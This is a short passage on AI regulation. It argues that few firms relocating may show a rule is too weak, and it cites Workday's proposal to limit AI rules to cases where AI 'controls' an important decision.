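A low relocation figure could also mean that the limit is too weak for anyone to bother leaving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of Workday, a recruiting software company that has proposed applying AI rules only where AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. That might leave out software that only gathers and combines information about candidates. Under a limit worded this way, the Dutch insurer might not need to leave Rotterdam.
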